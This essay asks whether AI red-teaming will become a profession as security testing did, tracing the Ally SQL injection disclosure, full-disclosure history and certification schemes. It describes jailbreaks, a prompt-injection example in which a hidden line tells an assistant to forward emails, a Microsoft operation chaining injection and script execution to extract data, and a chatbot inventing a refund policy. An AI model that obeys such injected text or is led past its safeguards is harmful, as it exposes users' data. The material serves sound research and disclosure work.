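# Software vulnerabilities and AI model failures: will AI red-teaming become a profession as security testing did?

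## How security testing became paid, certified work

Security testers attack computer systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. In the early 1990s, many of them did it as a hobby, and it had a bad reputation. Today people train for it, sit exams in it and earn a living from it. AI red-teamers similarly probe an AI model, or a product built on one, to find failures before they cause harm. The AI field borrowed the name from security, and the work may also follow security's path into certificates, job titles and professional bodies. Whether it can depends on what allowed security testing to become a profession, which was in good part the kind of flaw that testers look for.

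### One vulnerability, from discovery to publication

A software vulnerability is a condition in a program or system that lets someone violate its security policy, for instance by reading data that should stay private. SQL injection is a common kind. Most websites keep their data in a database and fetch it with queries in a language called SQL. Suppose a site's search form builds each query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor can then type a quotation mark followed by some SQL to end the intended query early and add commands that the database will run.

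In early 2026 a researcher named Drew Webber found this flaw in Ally, a WordPress accessibility add-on with more than 400,000 installations. Wordfence, the security company that handled his report, described it in *400,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Unauthenticated SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ally* (2026). An attacker could get in through the web address of a page rather than a form, because Ally pasted that address into a query. Ally's programmers had run the address through a cleaning function first, but the function only made it safe to use as a link. It let through the single quotes and brackets that an attacker needs to break out of a query.

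The page would not display the stolen data, so an attacker would have to infer it from response times. Each request would make the database check one guess about a password hash (the scrambled form in which a site stores a password), such as whether it begins with "a", and pause if the guess was right. A slow response would confirm the guess, and with enough requests the attacker could work out the whole hash.

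On 4 February, when the faulty code was five days old, Webber reported it to Wordfence's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities. He earned $800 for the report. On 13 February Wordfence confirmed that his proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack, succeeded, and sent the details to Elementor, the company behind Ally. Elementor replied two days later and released a corrected version on 23 February. The fix, a few lines long, leaves a placeholder in the query and passes the address in separately through WordPress's prepare function, so the database treats the address as text to compare and never as a command.

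Wordfence also gave the flaw an identifier, CVE-2026-2413, in CVE, a public list of known software vulnerabilities. Wordfence is one of the organisations authorised to add to the list. The entry in GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, shows that the company reserved the identifier on 12 February, while the flaw was still secret, and published the record on 11 March, a little over two weeks after the patch.

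The identifier came with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A formula calculates the score from eight answers, so anyone who gives the same answers gets the same score. Four answers describe how hard the attack is: an attacker can reach Ally over the internet, and the attack is not complicated, needs no account on the site, and works without tricking another user. The fifth is that the harm stays within the component under attack. The last three describe the damage: the attacker can read confidential data but cannot alter it or take the site down. If the attacker could do those things too, the score would be 9.8.

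Security people call this sequence coordinated disclosure. Someone reports a flaw privately and allows time for a fix before the details become public. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment, and assigns each participant a role. Webber was the finder and reporter, Wordfence the coordinator, and Elementor the vendor. The site owners were the deployers, who had to install the patch before it could protect them. Organisations now expect attackers' AI tools to find flaws at what CPO Magazine calls "machine speed", which puts pressure on the timetable, but the order of events has stayed the same.

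The routine depends on four properties of the flaw. It can be reproduced, so Wordfence could confirm it by running Webber's demonstration. It can be removed, because adding the placeholder to the query closes that way in. A security generalist can judge it. Nobody at Wordfence had to understand accessibility, or the businesses of the sites running Ally, to see that a stranger could read the password table. Finally, many parties can act on it. Elementor could patch the code, site owners could update or switch off the add-on, and Wordfence's firewall already blocked SQL injection attempts, even for customers on its free plan.

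Elementor's patch was remediation, which removes a flaw. The firewall was mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes exploitation less likely or less harmful. Many vulnerabilities are harder to remove than Ally's, and CERT/CC allows for this by planning "ideally" for a software patch, with workarounds and advice as the fallback. Still, people designed the system around flaws that can be removed.

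### How hackers became employees

People argued for years before settling on that order of events. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure since it opened in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. In the early 1990s, someone who reported a flaw this way had to wait for an intermediary to process the report, and the resulting advisory was often vague. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started an alternative called Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a vulnerability. The list's first archived message was an objection to a recent CERT advisory.

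Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes Bugtraq as a "trading zone" where hackers dealt with people writing from NASA and universities. Supporters of full disclosure, as the movement called itself, argued that attackers already knew many of the methods posted there and that system administrators could not defend against what they had never heard of. They also thought publicity would force software companies to fix their products. Opponents replied that the posts armed attackers and that pressuring companies this way amounted to extortion.

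Microsoft faced more of this pressure than anyone. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the hashed passwords from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw, but most of the security community disagreed. That summer Microsoft employees met three of the company's loudest critics over dinner in Las Vegas. One critic called the dinner a good first effort. Another, Peiter Zatko, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority. Microsoft went on to hire people from the hacker scene, including Window Snyder, who opened a conference for hackers at the company.

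Goerzen and Coleman attribute much of the change to reputation. *Wearing Many Hats*, the longer history from which they drew the article, describes how hackers used publicity stunts, the press and the terms "white hat" and "black hat" to present themselves as trustworthy. That seems right, but it must also have helped that others could verify a finding without checking the finder's credentials, an advantage few would-be professions have had. A self-taught teenager could post code demonstrating a flaw under a pseudonym, and a professor could run it that evening and find that it worked.

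Hackers then began to find jobs in security testing. Around the turn of the century, the security firm @stake acquired L0pht, the best-known hacker group in Boston. Jason Haddix, a security tester interviewed in HackerOne's *Hacker AFK*, remembers a crowd of "boutique consultancies" that let hackers work legitimately. Many such firms sold penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a computer system, within an agreed scope, that end in a report of findings. Governments put money into the field after the attacks of September 2001. Bug bounties, which pay hackers for each finding instead of by the day, grew into a second source of income. By 2020 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, had 1,700 companies and government agencies on its platform and hackers from 170 countries, according to Security Magazine's *HackerOne's 2020 Hacker Report*.

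The number of certificates also grew. The best known is probably the CISSP, a general security qualification from the membership body ISC2, while CREST specialises in certifying penetration testers. ITPro's *Why does cybersecurity still struggle with professionalization?* describes a confusing market caused by the industry's fragmentation, in which each awarding body built qualifications for its own niche and employers cannot always tell which one fits a job.

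The British government tried to bring some order to this by setting up the UK Cyber Security Council, which launched in 2021 and recognises four levels of expertise, from Associate to Chartered, across 15 specialisms. The first chartered professionals received their titles in October 2023, according to *Professionalisation and Inclusion*, a study from Warwick CIM at the University of Warwick. Uptake was modest, and only six of the specialisms were open when the study was written. ITPro counted 550 people registered at any level.

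Testers now need a Council title to work in CHECK, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on security. CHECK sets standards for tests on government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure, according to NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*. A November 2024 revision of NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced the old list of approved exams with Council titles. Team leaders must hold at least the Principal title and team members at least the Practitioner title. According to CREST, both also need a current technical certificate, which requires a new exam every three years. The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* states that leaders without a title by 31 March 2025 lost their place in the scheme until they got one. Existing members had a year longer.

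### A trade without a licence

CHECK is about the closest thing British testers have to a compulsory licence, and only those who want CHECK work need it. Security has no general licence to practise like the one doctors have. Ghana requires accreditation for people who work in cybersecurity, but ITPro names only Ghana and Singapore as having programmes comparable to Britain's. In most places, anyone can sell a penetration test to a client who agrees to it.

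Practitioners disagree about whether more closure would help. The Warwick researchers surveyed security workers and received ten comments about chartered status, five favourable and five negative or mixed. One supporter named penetration testing as an area where clients need a high degree of trust. A respondent who already held the title saw "absolutely no business or professional benefit" in it, and complained that government contracts went to the cheapest bidder. Ten comments are too few to show what the workforce thinks, but they suggest that a title can exist for some time before buyers will pay more for people who hold it.

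The US Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and engineering, whether the country should professionalise its security workers. A committee held three public workshops and heard "almost every imaginable point of view", according to the preface to its report. *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) concluded that the occupations in the field had "not yet sufficiently crystallized into specific professions". The threats and technologies were changing too fast, and employers were already short of people.

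In the chapter *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, the committee associated professional status with six mechanisms: a test of knowledge or performance, a course of study, a period of supervised experience, continuing education, a licence from a formal authority, and enforced ethical standards. An occupation can count as a profession without all six. The committee thought it was too early to introduce licences, at least across the whole field, because security engineering lacked the highly reliable methods of the engineering fields that license people.

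Before anyone professionalises a security occupation, the committee wanted to see that the occupation had well-defined characteristics. It listed four, and treated them as a measure of readiness, so that an occupation need not have every one:

- stable knowledge and skill requirements, meaning a common core against which to judge members, even if the rest keeps moving;
- stable roles, responsibilities and boundaries that mark the occupation off from others;
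- well-defined career ladders, with links to the mechanisms above;
- agreed ethical standards.

It also called for credible evidence of a problem in the existing workforce, such as missing skills, doubtful legitimacy or weak accountability, and a convincing argument that the proposed measure would fix it. The benefits then had to outweigh the drawbacks. New barriers to entry might shrink the supply of workers. A certificate might give employers false certainty about who is good, a concern in a field where some of the best people were self-taught. A standard might be out of date by the time it was agreed, or might discourage people from learning anything outside it.

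The committee found one compelling and widely agreed case for professionalisation, in digital forensics (the recovery of evidence from computers) when the results are for use in court. The expertise is narrow, law and procedure define the work, and certification with periodic renewal suits it. Even there, some agencies that employed forensic examiners did not want outside certification. The committee did not single out penetration testing, but a decade later penetration testing looks a stronger candidate than the security field as a whole. The task is bounded, the standard product is a report and, in Britain at least, there is a ladder of titles. Forensics and CHECK both have demanding customers. A court can reject evidence from an examiner it does not trust, and a ministry can refuse to let an untitled tester work on its network. Without such a customer, credentials in security have mostly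 remained optional.

### What it takes to own a problem

The council's criteria describe an occupation that is ready for professional status, but they do little to explain how one group comes to own a kind of work while another loses it. The sociologist Andrew Abbott developed a theory of this in *The System of Professions* (1988), drawing on the history of professions in England, France and the United States. In his theory, professions compete for jurisdiction, an occupation's recognised right to diagnose and treat a class of problems. Diagnosis means sorting a client's problem into a category the occupation knows, and treatment means acting on the problem. Inference is the reasoning a practitioner needs between the two when the category alone does not determine the treatment.

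A 2019 review, also called *The system of professions*, gives examples of how these contests end. Psychotherapists took over some of the clergy's work, while lawyers and accountants negotiated a way to coexist. Librarians turned cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, into a set of rules, and the work moved down to the clerical grades of their own profession. Abbott counts an occupation as a profession only if it can use abstract knowledge to take on new problems and claim them as its own. The reviewer thinks the theory is good at showing where occupations will compete but doubts that it can predict who will win, which is a reason for caution in applying it to work as new as AI red-teaming.

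Security testing fits the scheme, except that somebody else treats the problems testers diagnose. A tester who examines Ally can diagnose SQL injection, which a standard catalogue of weaknesses lists as CWE-89. The tester infers from a slow page that a query was built by pasting in user input, and knows how to fix it. But in CERT/CC's division of labour, the vendor prepares the patch and the reporter only confirms that it works. Diagnosing problems and prescribing fixes has been enough to support an occupation, presumably because the client's programmers can usually carry out the fixes.

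Diagnosis in security is also less settled than it appears from the Ally case. In a dissertation on the politics of cyber risk, Willers (2021) argues that statements about such risks involve interpretation and judgement, which encourages rival groups of experts to compete over them. His argument applies much more to large questions, such as how much danger a country or company faces, than to a single flaw that anyone can reproduce.

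### The terms for AI

In Cold War military exercises, the red team played the enemy. Security firms adopted the term for people who imitate a real attacker against a building or a network, and the AI field took it from them. The term's meaning became looser as it spread. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at the hacker conference DEF CON. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reported that the challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or to expose a fake credit card number, neither of which requires breaking into a computer.

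Those contestants were looking for model failures. A model failure is an output or action of an AI model that breaks its developer's policy or falls outside its intended use, whether or not an attacker is involved. The developer is the company that trains the model, and a deployer is a company that builds or runs a product on it. At a workshop in December 2024, participants from universities, government and companies acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no best practices. CSET (2025) noted that people often treated red-teaming as interchangeable with measuring what a model can do.

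A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from harmful behaviour. Developers limit access to models, train them to refuse certain requests, and add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. For example, a classifier might stop a question about making nerve gas before the model can answer it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a racist speech, but write it when the user asks for the same speech as dialogue for the villain of a play. The second request is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests.

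In prompt injection, a model follows instructions placed in material it reads, such as a web page, so the attack does not need a hostile user. Someone might ask an AI assistant to summarise a page on which a stranger has hidden a line telling it to forward the user's latest emails, and the assistant might do so. As in SQL injection, which the name echoes, the system mistakes outside text for a command, but language models have no safeguard as dependable as the placeholder that fixed Ally.

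## The case that security's path carries over

If an AI product is software, testing it may already be security work. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue this at length in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, calling AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, in which security teams imitate real attackers. Three of the seven authors work at the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that runs CERT/CC, so they know the vulnerability disclosure system well and have some stake in seeing it grow.

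They discuss teams and methods, not professions. Still, if they are right, there would be little need for a new profession. AI red-teaming would become a specialism within security, and security testers would learn it in addition to their existing trade. It might become the sixteenth specialism on the UK Cyber Security Council's list.

### Attackers take the easiest way in

An attacker who wants a company's customer records will trick its AI model or exploit a badly configured server, whichever is easier. Red teams exist to imitate attackers, so by this argument, a team that tests only the model or only the software around it is not doing its job.

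The experience of Microsoft's AI red team supports this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that the team had carried out by October 2024. In one, the testers wrote prompts in a language that is scarce in training data and got a product to reveal its internal Python functions. They then used prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. The attack depended both on the model following the injected instructions and on the software running the script it wrote.

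Some flaws in AI products have little to do with the model. The same team tested an AI service for processing video and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. An attacker could upload a specially written file that made the server send requests to internal systems the attacker could not reach directly. This is called server-side request forgery, and it is listed as CWE-918 in the same catalogue of weaknesses as SQL injection. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. A tester with no knowledge of language models could have found this flaw and explained how to fix it.

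The founder of Microsoft's team wrote in a column for SC Media that "traditional security exploits still rule" in AI products. Sinha and colleagues think the overlap will increase because developers keep wrapping more software around their models. They also point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts with the right controls around those parts. For example, a security team could accept that a model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions and make sure it has no access to anything worth stealing.

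The paper also argues from history. Security testing expanded to cover the internet, then cloud services, then connected devices, and each time testers learned the new technology while the field kept its structure. The paper gives these precedents only a sentence, and a sceptic could answer that a cloud server or an internet-connected camera fails in familiar ways, by letting a stranger read data or take control, whereas a chatbot can encourage someone to harm themselves without any break-in. Self-driving cars, which the paper mentions elsewhere, seem a better precedent, because security had to deal with a harm well outside the computer. Engineers built simulators to learn whether an attack on the cars' communication networks could cause a collision, though even that harm would begin with a break-in.

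Microsoft's own history offers some support for each side. Its AI red team grew out of the company's existing red teams and began by attacking machine learning systems much as security testers attacked other systems. When GPT-4 arrived, the team's tools stopped working. "We had to retool completely," the team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, says in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026). The people from security adapted, as Sinha and colleagues would predict. But the team also hired a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, which security teams did not need to do when their clients moved to the cloud.

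The last part of the argument is that security already has testing standards, disclosure procedures, tools and a community with its own ethics. Sinha and colleagues say that extending all this to AI, where possible, will be "easier, faster, and cheaper" than starting again. They do not estimate the saving, but the claim is plausible, since few people would want to repeat the years of quarrelling that led to coordinated disclosure. They also reject the idea that flaws without a patch put AI outside security, because security already includes such flaws. Examples are the Spectre flaws in processors and the insecure protocol, BGP, that routes internet traffic.

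### Two groups that rarely meet

Sinha and colleagues support their case with a comparison of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. The comparison comes from an earlier review, which six of the seven researchers also helped write. The review classified the papers by which stages of a security engagement they covered. These include pre-engagement, when testers and client agree on what to attack and how; scanning, when testers look for ways in; vulnerability analysis, when they work out which weaknesses are worth pursuing; and exploitation, when they attack.

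None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploitation of ordinary software. All of them reported attacking an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did. The review also found the two groups had separate researchers, conferences and resources.

The split is strikingly clean, but it shows what people publish, which may differ from what they do at work. An academic who writes about a new jailbreak usually has no client to agree a scope with, while commercial teams answer to clients or colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, list scanning as the first step of the FFmpeg operation. The comparison is good evidence that the two research communities ignore each other, but weaker evidence that working AI red teams skip the early stages.

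### What AI red-teamers would borrow

The first practice AI red teams would borrow from security testing is the threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what resources they have and which techniques they use. Security testers write one to focus their limited time on likely attacks. Sinha and colleagues complain that research on jailbreaks often leaves this out. Researchers compete to raise the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure, without asking whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams name a specific adversary and update the threat model with evidence about real attacks.

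Rules of engagement would come next. Before a security test begins, the testers and their host (the organisation under test) agree in writing on its scope, the threat model and which actions are off limits. The host says what it wants from the test, offers legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and lets them publish after a grace period. The testers stay within the agreed limits, put the host's priorities first and report what they find through the agreed channel. The two sides also agree on who is responsible for telling other affected companies.

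That last duty can be important. Sinha and colleagues cite researchers who found a way to make a model reveal parts of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A coordinator like those that have served software companies since 1988 might have warned Google before the release.

Finally, AI red-teamers would get better tools. Security testers share large, well-maintained collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which automate routine work and let a tester combine many techniques. Sinha and colleagues found that open-source tools for AI red-teaming were mostly research code that nobody maintained regularly. One exception is PyRIT, an open-source framework from Microsoft's team that rewrites prompts in different encodings, runs automated attacks and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues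 say it moved their work from fully manual probing to testing with automated support.

Security's practices of setting a clear scope, defining a realistic adversary and promising testers legal protection would probably help an AI red team, even if none of its members had ever tested a network.

### Disclosure for jailbreaks

Others have started with security's disclosure system. In September 2025, Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced AI, published advice on programmes that invite outsiders to report "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* describes the work as exploring "how far" security's approaches can help. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two agencies began with the NCSC's existing vulnerability disclosure toolkit and added what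 AISI had learned from judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

Their principles would be familiar to anyone who runs a bug bounty. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three of them. A programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

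The agencies warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, that a developer needs sound basic security first, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They also left open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. Ally's flaw had one severity score for every site that ran the add-on, but the same model bypass might be trivial in a writing assistant and serious in a product with access to medical records.

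Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, want to go further. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They object to broad confidentiality terms and unanswered reports, and ask developers to keep reporting channels open all year and publish their rubrics for grading jailbreaks. For the medium term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC.

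The clearinghouse would accept reports from users and outside researchers and grade them against one standard. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. After the embargo, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often and how badly each model had failed, and how long the fixes took. Parts of this system may already be forming. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process, though developers can choose whether to engage with it.

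The proposal follows the same order of events as security did but changes who can take part. Bugtraq took posts from anyone, whereas the clearinghouse would verify the identity of anyone who submits a report, because a working jailbreak for chemical weapons is dangerous to pass around. It would also bring in outside specialists to confirm that a model's answer is harmful. A newcomer with a jailbreak would therefore have less of the advantage that self-taught hackers once had.

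Supporters of the comparison with security also differ on whether to extend its institutions or copy them. Sinha and colleagues want to extend them, and attribute the idea of separate disclosure centres for AI to their opponents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave admire CERT/CC and would welcome a new body like it. The difference matters for the occupation because if reports of jailbreaks go to CERT/CC, security people will handle them and probably set the standards for good work. A new body could hire anyone and might develop its own standards, even if it took its procedures from security.

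### Are the two teams merging?

If Sinha and colleagues are right, companies with both kinds of red team should be bringing them together. Microsoft's two teams were still separate organisations in June 2026, according to CSO Online, but they were working more closely because of AI agents. These agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as searching databases and issuing refunds. Pete Bryan, the technical lead of the AI red team, said agents combine all the risks of traditional software with all those of AI, and that this is forcing the two kinds of team to converge.

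Bryan also told CSO Online that the "AI" in the name would at some point become almost redundant, and the work would just be called red-teaming. He may have been predicting that AI red-teaming will stop being a separate specialism, or he may have meant only that all red-teamers will soon have AI tools, since his next sentence was about everyone using AI to improve their work. The article predicts that testing AI systems will remain a distinct challenge. Bryan's remarks about agents are stronger evidence for convergence, and they concern products that can act, where a security tester's skills are most obviously useful.

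### Shared methods, separate occupations

Even if all of security's methods transferred to AI, that would not settle who does the work. Actuaries and epidemiologists both estimate death rates, often with similar statistics, but belong to different professions. Security itself took red-teaming from the military and remained a separate occupation. Abbott's theory distinguishes professions by the problems they have jurisdiction over, and two occupations can use the same techniques on different problems.

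Attackers may treat AI and software as one target, but protecting it may still take several trades. A burglar does not care whether he gets in through a window or a lock, yet householders call a glazier for one and a locksmith for the other. Sinha and colleagues answer their critics by saying that even if AI and software are different in kind, their vulnerabilities are not, because attackers follow the path of least resistance through both. This argument does not settle the question either, but it does show that somebody has to examine the whole system, which is a good reason to put AI specialists and security testers on the same team.

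People outside security are already using red-teaming. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events to examine how people are adapting the method to generative AI, and leaves open who should take part. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) agrees with Sinha and colleagues that testers concentrate too much on the model, but calls for them to study how models, users and their surroundings affect one another, which is a wider subject than security. Microsoft also looked beyond security in July 2026, when it set up a network of outside experts, an arrangement it copied from security. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* praises security's tradition of independent research and responsible disclosure, then says that many of the most serious failures require knowledge of a field, language or region that no single internal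 team can have.

### When nobody is breaking in

The premise about the weakest link works best for attacks on products. Prompt injection fits it well because an outsider wants a user's data, the user wants to keep it, and the model is one of several ways to get it. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, sometimes allowing an attacker to run code. Buffer overflows were a major problem in the early 2000s. Programmers never eliminated them, but layers of defence have made them much less of a threat. If that forecast is right, prompt injection will become ordinary security work.

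Other failures involve no attacker. CSO Online cites the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on it, and the airline had to answer for the mistake in court. Microsoft's team also imitates people with no bad intentions. Its testers have posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another operation they asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, ran each prompt 50 times and counted the men and women in the results. Nobody in these tests was looking for the easiest way in, so testers can't decide where to look by finding the weakest link.

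Misuse is a harder case because the adversary is the customer. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent has a legitimate account and wants only the answer, so breaking into the company's database would not help. The adversary may still look for an easier target, but that target is likely to be a different model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests by Scale AI with 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave answers that broke the testers' rules 44% of the time. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

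A penetration tester who finds the weakest link can usually tell the client to fix it. A tester working for the developer of one of those two best models could usefully report that would-be attackers will turn to other companies' models, but the client cannot fix those. The Scale AI team also counts it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request, since most people who ask for help with security are defenders. The tester then has to judge what a good answer would have been, as well as whether the model gave a bad one.

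Sinha and colleagues acknowledge much of this, including that cyber red-teaming has mainly dealt with harm to organisations, while AI can also harm its users and society at large. They propose that security teams consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about weapons. The security team would stay in charge of the engagement, but it would depend on people from other professions to diagnose the most dangerous findings.

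## The case that model failures are a different kind of problem

The argument that AI's flaws differ from ordinary software vulnerabilities began largely among security people who wanted their system for managing vulnerabilities to cover AI. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, as Ally's flaw did. The four researchers, all at the Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, hoped a shared list would start a conversation between academics, who had published some 1,900 papers on attacking AI models, and the security teams protecting systems that used such models.

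### A CVE for a T-shirt

Their first candidate was gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a model in many small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC had already published a warning that an attacker can make image-recognition and similar models trained this way misclassify inputs. Spring and colleagues concluded that the warning qualified for an identifier on a strict reading of CVE's rules. But nobody owns gradient descent, so there was no vendor to write a patch. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and since a model steering a car might have been trained this way, the severity score was 10, the maximum. Nobody knew a secure way to use the method, so the entry would stay open indefinitely. Several people at CERT/CC thought the problem belonged in the catalogue of general weaknesses, alongside SQL injection, rather than in a list of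 specific vulnerabilities.

The second candidate was more concrete. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt with a pattern that hid its wearer from two popular models for detecting people in images. Those models have names and versions, as software products do, and a security team could respond to the T-shirt by making everyone on the premises wear a uniform or by switching to infrared cameras, which are much harder to fool with a pattern. But at the time, an attacker who knew a model's defences could fool any trained model, so every model would reach its users with an unresolved entry on the list.

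Spring and colleagues called the changes "simultaneously minor and revolutionary" and recommended neither for nor against them. CVE's rules could stay the same, and the new entries would be few compared with the roughly 20,000 added each year. But the entries would describe flaws that nobody knew how to fix, and the analysts who handled them would have to learn machine learning. The researchers suggested that a specialist response team might take on the work, as such teams already do for industrial control systems. That would have made AI another branch of security. They left out fairness because people do not usually consider it a security question.

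### Two lists of differences

Dempsey and Grotto, in their 2021 working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, also wanted to apply security's disclosure policies to AI. Lohn and Hoffman, in *Securing AI*, a 2022 brief for CSET, listed four differences with AI that those policies would have to handle.

The first difference was that patches for machine learning tend to be partial and expensive. OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3 because correcting the data and retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. The second, which follows from the first, was that vendors release systems with weaknesses they know about. Third, some systems adapt to their users, as a phone does when it adjusts to its owner's face, so an attack on one copy may fail on the next. Finally, published attacks were often of little use to a real attacker. A pattern painted on a missile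 launcher, for example, has to hide it from every angle, because one clear frame is enough to reveal it.

Lohn and Hoffman admitted exceptions to all four. Fixes for Spectre took a long time to arrive and slowed computers down. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service hard because the service still relied on an old version of Windows with no patch for the flaw. Lohn and Hoffman took cases like these as a guide to what AI would bring, so the difference is one of degree, in that problems unusual in software would be normal in AI.

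Lohn and Spring then helped to organise a workshop in July 2022 with Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), lists four ways that AI vulnerabilities differ from those in conventional software. Two match items on the earlier list. Patching is difficult, and a vulnerability may exist in only one version of a model or vanish when the developer retrains it. The first new item is that a model's weaknesses arise from the interaction of its training data and training method, rather than from a programmer's mistake in particular lines of code, and testers cannot try every possible input to find them. The second is that people are often deeply unsure what counts as a vulnerability.

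The report dropped the point about impractical attacks from the list, although it still criticized researchers for studying unrealistic ones. That point is weaker now. Lohn and Hoffman were thinking mainly of image recognition, where an attack depends on light and camera angles. By contrast, anyone can copy and paste a prompt that attacks a chatbot. Musser and colleagues noted that soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, users were working together on prompts that made it ignore its safety guidelines.

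Despite their list, Musser and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they did not view vulnerabilities in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, as "different in kind from other types of vulnerabilities", including those in older machine learning models. Participants in the workshop also did not think the differences justified a separate set of processes. But Musser and colleagues added that assessing AI vulnerabilities takes expertise that security practitioners do not have, and warned organisations against giving the job to their existing security teams without more training and resources.

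An organisation could therefore handle AI vulnerabilities through its security procedures and still need different people to find and judge them. Whether AI red-teaming becomes a profession probably depends more on who has the expertise than on which procedures they follow.

### What counts as a failure

Researchers who attack AI models study "adversarial examples", inputs that someone has altered to make a model perform badly. Musser and colleagues use sunglasses to illustrate the uncertainty about what counts as one. Sunglasses make it harder for facial recognition to identify the wearer, so they could fit the definition, but people also wear them to block the sun.

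Suppose a company uses facial recognition to open its front door, and the door stays shut when an employee arrives in sunglasses. This is an ordinary error, or perhaps not an error at all if the company never promised that the system would work when people cover their eyes. Now suppose the police use the same system to look for a suspect in a crowd, and he puts on sunglasses to avoid being found. The model fails to make a match for the same reason, but the police may well call this an attack, while a protester who did the same thing might say he had a right to do it. If someone instead wears glasses with a printed pattern that makes the office system misidentify him as the chief executive, nearly everyone will agree that the system has a vulnerability.

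Telling the employee from the suspect requires knowing what the operator wanted from the system and whether the wearer was entitled to defeat it, because nothing inside the model distinguishes the two cases.

CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which Spring and colleagues and Musser and colleagues both use, refers to the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". For most software, an implicit policy is enough. Nobody needed a document to know that strangers should not read the password tables of sites running Ally. A policy for a general-purpose chatbot has to cover medical questions, jokes, fiction and chemistry homework, and reasonable people disagree about how a model should handle each of them. Writing the policy down resolves only some of these disagreements. For example, a rule against helping people to build weapons does not settle whether a model may explain how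 a famous bomb worked.

Software has some of the same trouble, because CVE has no strict definition of a vulnerability. If a product's owner considers something a vulnerability, it counts as one. Musser and colleagues thought this flexibility might accommodate some of the ambiguity in AI, but pointed out that the owner can be hard to identify when one organisation trains a model and another adapts it. Letting owners decide also gives developers a large say in what counts as a failure of their own products. How they use it is still unclear. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) described the way AI vendors define and structure their disclosure policies as "largely undocumented" in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*.

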